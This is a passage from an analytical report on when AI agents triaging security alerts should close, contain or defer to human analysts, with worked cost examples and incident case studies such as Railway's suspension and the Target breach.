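In the earlier queue of 1,000 alerts with ten attacks, an agent's filter that removes 90% of the false positives and 35% of the attacks would close 891 false positives and an average of 3.5 attacks. It would leave 99 false positives and an average of 6.5 attacks. These illustrative rates come from the simulation and aren't estimates for any real company.

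The table shows the average number of attacks found, assuming analysts read at random within each group and recognise every attack they read.

| Alerts the team can read | No filter | Filter, closed alerts never read | Filter, closed alerts read last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 450 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 650 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.5 | 10 |

With the filter, a team that can read 100 alerts finds about six attacks instead of one, but a team that can read all 1,000 finds 3.5 fewer. The break-even point is 650 alerts, because a team that reads 65% of an unfiltered queue finds 65% of the attacks, the same share the filter keeps. If Dropzone's survey is right that 55% of alerts are never investigated, a typical team reads about 450 of every 1,000 and would find two more attacks with the filter. Teams that already read the most suspicious alerts first would gain less.

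In the last column, the agent moves the alerts it would have closed to the back of the queue. The team still reads the same number of alerts, but it spends any time left after the first 105 or so on the ones the agent moved back. At these rates, no team does worse than it would without the filter. The 3.5 attacks are permanently missed only if the company treats the agent's closures as final.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing filters by how much they shorten the queue at the same rate of missed attacks. A buyer can't compare them by the number of false positives removed, because a filter that closed every alert would remove them all. Ndichu and colleagues also recommend testing a filter on alerts that came after the ones it was trained on, and reporting how its performance declines over time.

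### Reading the alerts that the agent closed

Analysts miss some of the attacks they review. In Bono's trial, those who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly dismissed, compared with 17% for those who saw no verdict. The next table applies the trial's error rates to all 894.5 closed alerts in the example. The rates come from outsiders judging emails, so this too is only an illustration.

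| Review of the closed alerts | Agent's verdict hidden | Agent's verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks recovered | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Attacks recovered per 1,000 alerts read | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Alerts read per attack recovered | 308 | 473 |
| New false alarms | 312 | 125 |

Hiding the agent's verdict catches one more attack but adds 187 false alarms. By comparison, an analyst who misses 17% of attacks would find one attack for every 20 alerts read among those the agent left open. When time is short, analysts should therefore read the open alerts before the closed ones.

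The value of reviewing closed alerts depends on what happens after an analyst flags one. At the earlier figure of $1 million in losses prevented per contained attack, catching 2.9 missed attacks is worth $2.9 million. If each false alarm leads to a second look that costs $100, the 312 false alarms cost about $31,000 and the review is clearly worthwhile. If each leads directly to a needless containment at $50,000, they cost $15.6 million. Analysts who review closed alerts should therefore be able to request a closer look without triggering containment.

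Removing the label from the screen also doesn't hide the agent's verdict if analysts know that the agent closed every alert in a folder. A company can avoid this by mixing closed alerts into the ordinary queue.

### Rejecting false alarms or recovering attacks

Context helps analysts reject false alarms much more often than it helps them catch missed attacks. Suppose an analyst can explain half of the 99 false positives that the agent left open as benign triggers. The analyst can then settle about 50 of the 105.5 open alerts. The 894.5 closed alerts contain only 3.5 attacks, and context can recover one only if it contradicts the agent's reason for closing the alert, as when the agent relied on a migration that the finance department has since postponed. If that applies to two attacks, context helps with about one in 450 closed alerts, roughly 200 times less often than with open ones.

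A recovered attack is worth far more than a few minutes saved on a false alarm, so frequency alone doesn't settle the matter. In this example, with attacks making up 1% of alerts, reading the closed alerts would still be worth the cost. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same ten attacks would be in a queue of 100,000 alerts, of which the agent would close about 90,000. If an analyst's time costs $20 per alert, reading all the closed alerts would cost $1.8 million, or $900,000 for each of the two attacks that context could recover. The cost of new false alarms would probably cancel any remaining gain. At realistic base rates, an analyst's context is more useful on the alerts the agent leaves open than in a general search through those it closes.

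The university analysts whom Banstola and colleagues studied already worked this way, since nearly all their changes made the agent's verdicts less alarming.

Context can still prevent missed attacks if the agent has it before making a decision. In Canale's test, facts about people and machines led the agent to leave alerts open for about seven more attacks, so nobody had to read closed alerts to find them. An analyst who hears that a migration has been postponed should therefore correct the record the agent uses, so that later decisions don't rely on outdated information.

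To find attacks that the agent has wrongly closed, the analyst needs a shorter list of alerts to check. The agent can make this possible by recording the fact that each closure depends on, so that the analyst can select closures by the type of reason. Suppose 100 of the closures in the example rely on a launch, a merger or maintenance, and these include two of the 3.5 wrongly closed attacks. An analyst who knows what really happened that night would find one attack for every 50 alerts read, instead of one for every 256 across all the closed alerts. Someone who knows the business is also well placed to check this kind of reason.

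### Random audits and staged attacks

A company might instead estimate how many attacks its agent dismisses by auditing a random sample of closed alerts. At a base rate of 0.01%, about one in every 26,000 alerts closed by the agent in the example would be an attack, so an analyst who audited 50 a day would find one roughly every two working years. Finding no attacks is also weak evidence that the agent rarely misses them. If a random sample of 1,000 closed alerts contains none, attacks could still make up as much as 0.3% of all closed alerts, nearly 80 times the share in the example.

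Random audits are much better at finding bad reasons for closing alerts than at finding missed attacks, because bad reasons are probably far more common. If 5% of closures cite a maintenance ticket that doesn't cover the account or machine in the alert, a random sample of 60 closures has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An analyst who finds one can then look for the same mistake in other closures. The analyst should judge each alert before reading the agent's reason for closing it.

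Staged attacks are a better way to measure missed attacks, because the company knows which alerts they caused. If an agent closes 21 of 60 staged attacks, its loss rate is 35%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Canale proposes replaying simulated attacks every night and treating a marked drop in performance as a failed test. A company could run such tests after each new batch of exemptions to see which attacks the exemptions hide. Testing only familiar attacks would understate the loss rate, as the gap between 88% and 17% in the simulation suggests.

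### Exemptions that expire

An exemption for maintenance should end when the maintenance does. If someone exempts a server for a four-hour job and nobody removes the exemption, it covers all 8,760 hours of the next year, and an attack on any night would still fall within it.

Expiry dates bring some false positives back and create work. A company with 200 standing exemptions that each last 90 days has to review about two a day, and a busy analyst may start renewing them without checking. Some of this work is avoidable. For scheduled jobs, software can end the exemption when staff close the change ticket, or at a set time if they forget. For standing exemptions, the system's owner can confirm that the reason still holds, which a security analyst may not know.

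A company can also hold exempted alerts instead of discarding them. When the maintenance ends, an agent compares them with the record of the work and escalates any that the work doesn't explain. This is too late to stop someone who copies a database and leaves within the four hours, but an intruder who created an account during the maintenance to use later may not have used it yet.

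## When to wait for a person and how to divide the decision

An attacker can keep working while an agent waits for an analyst's answer. The fifth premise therefore also depends on how much damage an attack does before the answer arrives, and on whether the agent can limit that damage.

### How fast attackers move and people answer

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move to a second machine after first gaining access. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reports that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025 and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The company calls the average a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access. For a suspicious bulk copy,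 the four-minute figure matters more than breakout time, because a thief who already has the right account doesn't need a second machine.

Mandiant, which belongs to Google and sells incident response, reports an even shorter time in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). In intrusions where one criminal group broke in and passed the access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud (2026) concludes that triage at human speed is now "obsolete".

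That conclusion goes too far, because the 22 seconds end when the second group has access, which may be long before it does anything. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the hand-off is almost immediate and the second group can start later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In one of them, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, and the attack ended in ransomware. An analyst who dealt with the first infection within an hour might have prevented the ransomware.

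Other intruders are in no hurry. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) contrasts criminals who want immediate impact with spies and North Korean workers hired under false identities, who went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases. Organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves took about nine days, so a 20-minute wait for approval would have added less than 0.2%. But the damage isn't spread evenly over those nine days, and 20 minutes can matter a great deal once an intruder starts encrypting files.

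Both companies benefit when customers worry about speed. They also see different attacks, and SANS cautions that each organisation's statistics reflect its own cases.

Good measurements of how long people take to approve a response are harder to find. Badlani and Bansal, who work in security at the software companies Figma and Webflow, put it at "minutes to hours" in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (2026), but they didn't measure it. Individual cases vary widely. Eye Security's analyst identified a supplier's tool in five minutes, Cloudflare's staff took more than two hours to become confident about the cause of their outage, and the Australian census team took about seven hours to establish that nobody had stolen data. Badlani and Bansal also cite a survey by the vendor Vectra AI in which 63% of alerts went unaddressed.

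AI may make attacks even faster. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish, recovering from a failed login in 31 seconds. But according to Badlani and Bansal, people still stepped in at four to six critical points in an AI-driven campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, so those attackers evidently thought some decisions were worth waiting for a person to make.

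### What a delay costs

The bulk copy in the earlier example had a 20% chance of being an attack, and needlessly isolating the server cost $50,000. Suppose a real attack does $10,000 of damage a minute, up to a total of $1 million, and an analyst always gives the right answer after *t* minutes.

Isolating the server at once costs 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000 on average. Leaving the copy running until the analyst answers costs an average of 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 a minute, so waiting is cheaper only if the answer comes in less than 20 minutes.

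On launch day, needless isolation costs $500,000, so isolating at once costs $400,000 on average. Waiting costs at most $200,000 on average, because the attack can't do more than $1 million of damage, so waiting is cheaper however long the analyst takes. A quick answer is still valuable, since each minute sooner saves $2,000.

When isolation is the better choice without an analyst, the longest wait worth accepting is

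(1 − *p*) × *C* / (*p* × damage per minute)

where *p* is the chance of an attack and *C* the cost of needless isolation. The result is very sensitive to the speed of the attack.

| Time the attack needs to do $1 million of damage | Longest wait worth accepting on an ordinary day |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 100 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 day | 4.8 hours |

A company can't wait for someone to find a laptop and log in when it faces the fastest thieves, but it has time to call several people if a spy is copying a little data each day.

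A typical response time can also mislead. Suppose analysts answer three-quarters of requests in five minutes and the rest only after two hours, when the attack has done all its damage. The median wait is five minutes, but waiting costs $57,500 on average, more than isolating the server at once. If the agent isolates the server when nobody has answered by a five-minute deadline, the average cost falls to $20,000. On launch day, however, if the deadline passes, the agent should leave the copy running and call someone else.

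### Isolating first and asking afterwards

The agent can also isolate the server while it waits, if someone can undo the isolation. Suppose isolation costs $1,000 a minute, so the $50,000 represents 50 minutes offline. If the agent isolates the server first and the server is released after 20 minutes when the copy is harmless, the average cost is 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000. Isolating without asking costs $40,000 on average, as does leaving the copy running for those 20 minutes.

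While the agent waits, isolation is the cheaper state if the chance of an attack exceeds

cost of isolation per minute / (cost of isolation per minute + damage per minute)

In this example, that is 9%. On launch day, when isolation costs $10,000 a minute, it is 50%, so the agent should leave the copy running while it asks. It should do the same on an ordinary day if it finds a precise migration record, which lowered the chance of an attack to 0.8%. Checking the change calendar takes an agent seconds, so it should do that before it isolates anything.

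Some precautions are much narrower than isolation. In its interview with Aaron Bugal of Sophos, PCQuest describes stopping a suspicious program from reaching other systems, or stopping a user from opening more sessions, before the investigation ends. Neither would stop a copy already under way. For a migration between two of the company's own servers, the agent could block transfers to outside addresses and let the internal copy continue. This would barely disrupt a genuine migration, but a thief could still collect the data on an internal server and send it out later.

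### When the analyst makes mistakes

So far the analyst has always been right. Now suppose the analyst clears 10% of attacks and mistakes 10% of harmless copies for attacks.

| Response | Average cost if the analyst is always right | Average cost with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once and never ask | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Leave running for 20 minutes, then follow the analyst | $40,000 | $60,000 |
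| Isolate for 20 minutes, then follow the analyst | $16,000 | $38,400 |

The longest acceptable wait while the copy runs falls from 20 minutes to about nine. If the analyst wrongly clears 20% of attacks, even an instant answer is no better than isolating immediately.

Isolating a server first prevents damage while the analyst decides, but if the analyst wrongly releases it, the attack can still do its full $1 million of damage. If the analyst never mistakes a harmless copy for an attack but releases the server in more than 12% of real attacks, the company would do better to leave every server isolated. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw no verdict missed 17% of malicious emails. Judging emails is a different task, but the result suggests that an error rate above 12% is plausible.

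A company can reduce the harm from a wrong release by having the agent keep watching the server. It can also require a specific reason for the release, such as a ticket that matches the account and destination.

### Automatic actions that locked out legitimate users

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, which hosts software for other developers. In Railway's *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write that the suspension took down the company's dashboard and part of its network. The outage then spread to customers' software hosted elsewhere as stored network routes expired. TechRadar reports that the suspension was part of an automated sweep that also hit other accounts, and that the suspension ended nine minutes after the problems began.

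Lifting the suspension didn't immediately restore service, because the machines had stopped and their disks were inaccessible. A timeline by Private DevOps shows that the first disk came back 40 minutes later and the network more than three hours later. The Stack reports that the whole outage lasted eight hours and that Railway spends about $2 million a month with Google. A rule requiring a phone call before suspending any customer of that size might have prevented the outage.

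The time a server takes to restart can eliminate the benefit of isolating it first. In the bulk-copy example, if the server needs 30 minutes to recover after a 20-minute isolation, the average cost rises from $16,000 to $40,000. An eight-hour recovery would raise it to $400,000. Similarly, Badlani and Bansal consider revoking a login easy to undo where software issues new ones automatically, but effectively irreversible where a replacement takes a support ticket and two working days.

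The scope of an action also matters. InfoQ (2026) points out that a company can spread its service over several data centres and still lose everything when the provider suspends its account. An agent that can only isolate one machine can't make a mistake that large. Nobody has said publicly what triggered Google's sweep, so the case shows the danger of automatic suspension but not how an AI agent would have decided.

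Microsoft's customers had a similar experience on Easter Sunday, 20 April 2025. Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft had mistakenly stored some login tokens, which keep users signed in, in its logs and cancelled them as a precaution. This triggered alerts that users' credentials might have leaked. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* attributes the resulting lockouts to a new tool for revoking stolen credentials, although Microsoft attributed the problem to the logging error.

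Microsoft had the information that would have explained the alerts, and a customer's analyst had no way of knowing it. But some customers had their own evidence that a leak was unlikely. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, affected accounts had unique passwords that nobody had used elsewhere. Microsoft also gave customers differing explanations, so even asking the company did not produce a quick, reliable answer.

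### A warning that nobody used

Target depended on someone acting on alerts in 2013 because automatic deletion of malware was switched off. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and outside analyses, the attackers installed software for moving stolen data out of the network on 30 November, and Target's detection tool raised urgent alerts. Ordinary antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The attackers began moving data out on 2 December, so a person had about two days after the urgent alerts to act before the first theft. Target learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. The attackers took the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers.

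The staff may have taken the alerts for false positives. The tool labeled them "malware.binary", a generic name that gave the staff little reason to treat one alert differently from the next. The attackers had also named their software after a legitimate IT product and sent the data out during busy shopping hours. An analyst who knew that late November is a retailer's busiest time could easily have found the extra traffic normal.

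Automatically deleting the malware might have helped, but the attackers had been in the network since 12 November and could have reinstalled it. A deadline for answering alerts would have addressed the actual failure better. If nobody had answered an urgent alert within an hour, the tool could have blocked the server's outgoing transfers and called a manager.

Faster approval would not have helped Target, because nobody was going to answer. It would have helped Railway only if the approver had known whose account it was. Three publicised failures can't show whether automatic action or human inaction does more harm overall.

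### Who has the authority to decide

In their guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Nelson and colleagues involve people beyond the analyst and the AI agent in the decision. Leaders may keep authority over high-impact actions, such as shutting down a critical service. System owners may have useful insight into what to protect or restore first. Incident responders analyse the evidence and act to limit damage. A written policy should state who may disconnect or shut down equipment, and an outside provider's contract should state whether the provider may do so.

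Under the guidance, organisations should allow responders to choose and carry out containment by hand, "instead of or in addition to" automated measures. They should also consider letting software contain some incidents by itself, for instance by quarantining malware or moving an infected machine to an isolated network, and letting internet and cloud providers act automatically against large floods of traffic. The guidance therefore doesn't require a person to approve every action.

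Much of the delay that advocates of autonomy complain about comes from settling these questions during the attack. Nelson and colleagues note that choosing a containment measure manually can be faster and easier when the criteria are set in advance. One suggested criterion is how long the measure should last, from an emergency workaround that someone must remove within hours to a permanent fix. An agent's isolation of a server should be temporary, so it needs an expiry time and a named person to decide what happens when it expires.

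Antipov would limit an agent's authority to block systems, lock out employees and close investigations more strictly than its authority to investigate. The limit on closing investigations is the least obvious, but a wrongly closed alert can do more lasting harm than a wrongly isolated laptop, whose owner will complain within minutes. Badlani and Bansal count alert triage among the reversible tasks that a machine can take over. An analyst can reopen a closed alert with one click, but nobody will do so without a reason to look at it again, and the attacker carries on in the meantime.

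### Five ways to divide the decision

| Arrangement | Business context it can use | Delay before containment | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whatever the approver knows at that moment | Until the approver answers | Nobody answers, or the approver agrees out of habit |
| Veto after the action | Whatever the supervisor or the affected users know | None | The harm is done before anyone objects |
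| Rules set in advance by people who know the business | Costs, owners and planned events | None | Something unforeseen happens, or the rule is out of date |
| A specific question to the person who would know | The one fact that matters | Until that person answers, unless the agent isolates first | The person is asleep, answers carelessly or is the attacker |
| Deferral when missing context could change the decision | Whatever the chosen person knows, on a few alerts | None on most alerts | The agent is wrongly confident and never asks |

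Having an analyst approve each action is the easiest arrangement to explain to a regulator, but it ignores the limits of the analyst's attention. An agent that investigates 200 alerts a day and proposes two steps for each sends 400 requests. At one minute per request, the analyst would spend nearly seven hours a day on approvals, and a minute is too short to discover that someone has postponed a migration. When the agent is nearly always right, the analyst also has little reason to look closely.

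A veto avoids those requests. It works well for actions that annoy someone immediately, because the affected employee will supply the missing context without being asked. But if an agent needlessly isolates a server at midnight and nobody tries to use it until eight, the server is offline for 480 minutes before anyone objects, which costs the company $480,000 at the rate in the example. An agent that acts under a veto therefore has to tell the people affected at once, and someone has to be awake to receive the message.

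Rules set in advance are best for information about costs. A product manager can say weeks beforehand what an hour offline would cost on launch day, but not whether that day's traffic will contain an attack. The agent can use that figure to calculate its own threshold for containment. A rule might forbid the agent to isolate the web servers between eight and two on launch day, and require it to block suspicious outgoing transfers and call the launch manager instead. The rule should expire when the launch ends. It should also be confidential, because an intruder who reads it learns which machines the agent won't isolate.

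If the owner of the migration is online, they may answer a specific question within a minute. Suppose the owner answers 60% of questions in five minutes, and an analyst settles the rest after 30. If the server is isolated in the meantime, the average cost is $12,000, half the cost of sending every question to the analyst.

People can easily answer yes to "Is this migration yours?" without checking the account name, especially if they did start a migration tonight. "Which account and servers are you using tonight?" takes a little longer to answer, but the agent can compare the reply with the logs. An intruder who controls the owner's account may also control the owner's email and chat, so the agent should ask through another channel, such as a phone number from the staff directory.

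These arrangements can work together on one alert. For the bulk copy on an ordinary night, the agent would first check the change calendar. If it found no matching record, it would isolate the server under a rule the server's owner had approved and ask the migration team which account and servers they were using. If nobody replied within ten minutes, it would pass the case to an analyst. The analyst would then have the logs and know that the agent had found no change record and the migration team had not replied, which is more useful than a request to approve or reject.

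### When missing context could change the decision

An agent that asks about everything soon gets careless answers, so it needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking. An upper limit is easy to calculate. Without an answer, the company chooses the cheaper of isolating and leaving the copy running, and still pays the expected cost of being wrong. A perfect and immediate answer would remove that cost, so it is worth

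the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *C* and *p* × *L*

where *L* is the $1 million loss that containment prevents.

| Chance of an attack | Most a perfect answer could save on an ordinary day | On launch day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 | $100 |
| 5% | $47,500 | $50,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| 95% | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Asking a person is worth most when the agent could reasonably decide either way and a mistake would be expensive. For an ordinary alert with a 0.01% chance of being an attack, even perfect knowledge of the business saves at most $100, and a typical answer is far from perfect. When the chance is 95%, the answer could save $2,500 on an ordinary day, but an attack left running costs $9,500 a minute on average, so the agent shouldn't leave it running for even 20 seconds to ask.

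A perfect answer about the 20% alert is worth five times as much on launch day as on an ordinary day. Launch day is the example's clearest case for human review because both mistakes are expensive. A company could prepare by having the people who know the launch available for the few hours when their answers matter most.

Real answers are worth less than the limit. On an ordinary day, when attackers did not time their work to the migration, the migration record saved $20,000 of the possible $40,000. The agent must therefore estimate how likely each answer is and whether any would change its action. If it would isolate the server whatever the migration team said, it has no reason to wait for the reply.

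The weak point is the agent's own estimate of *p*. An agent that treats an empty search as proof that no attack happened may put the chance of an attack at 0.01% when it is 20%, and conclude that no question is worth asking. It will then be most confident in the cases where a person should intervene. Requiring the agent to ask a question whenever its reason for closing an alert depends on something it hasn't verified, such as an assumption that the copying was part of a migration, would partly fix this.

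### Learning when to defer

A company can also train software to make this choice from past cases. Researchers call this learning to defer. The software estimates, for each alert, how costly the agent's mistakes would be and how costly the person's would be. It passes the alert to the person when

expected cost of the person's mistakes + cost of asking and waiting < expected cost of the agent's mistakes

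This differs from the common practice of escalating whatever the agent is unsure about to a person. Suppose that asking a person and waiting for the answer costs $500 per alert.

| Kind of alert | Agent's expected mistakes | Analyst's expected mistakes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware | $200 | $300 | Agent decides |
| Unexpected change to a server | $3,000 | $1,000 | Pass to the analyst |
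| Unfamiliar encrypted traffic | $8,000 | $9,000 | Agent decides |

A rule based only on the agent's uncertainty would send the encrypted traffic to the analyst first, although the analyst is slightly worse than the agent at judging it. The analyst's time is better spent on the server change, where knowing about planned work helps. If neither the agent nor the analyst is good enough at judging the encrypted traffic, the company needs a third option, such as a specialist or a precaution that causes little disruption.

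To train such software, the company needs three things for each past alert: what the agent could see, what a person decided, and what was actually happening. Records of the third are scarce. Suppose the company wants 50 real attacks in each of five kinds of alert, to estimate how often analysts miss them. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, it would need about 2.5 million alerts with a human decision on each. An analyst who handles 5,000 alerts a year would take 500 years to produce them. Staged attacks can greatly reduce the number of alerts needed, but the software then learns how well analysts recognise staged attacks rather than real ones.

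The data on human decisions can also be misleading. If analysts see only the alerts that the agent escalates, the software has no data on how they would judge the rest, though audits of closed alerts can provide some. If analysts made the recorded decisions without seeing the agent's verdict, the software will overestimate how accurately they decide after seeing a wrong verdict, as Bono's trial suggests.

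Business context is a further difficulty because the most useful facts are, by definition, missing from the data. The data won't show, for example, that the finance department has postponed its migration. The software can still learn that analysts often correct the agent on alerts about finance servers at the end of a quarter, and pass those alerts to an analyst even without the reason for the corrections. That pattern may disappear when one well-informed analyst leaves or goes on holiday. The software should therefore track who is on duty and whether the people that analyst usually calls are awake.

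Most companies will start with something simpler. Badlani and Bansal recommend running an agent in "shadow mode", in which it judges every alert but takes no action, and comparing its recommendations with the team's decisions. Once the agent reaches a set accuracy on one type of alert, it is allowed to act on that type only. Shadow mode would also produce pairs of independent decisions that software could later use to learn when to defer.

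For that step, however, a company should add up what the agent's mistakes would have cost, including any staged attacks it would have closed and any launch-day servers it would have isolated. Accuracy is the wrong measure because if one alert in 10,000 is an attack, an agent that closes every alert is right 99.99% of the time. The company should also add up the cost of its analysts' mistakes and delays on the same alerts before it decides whether the agent should wait for the analysts or the analysts for the agent.
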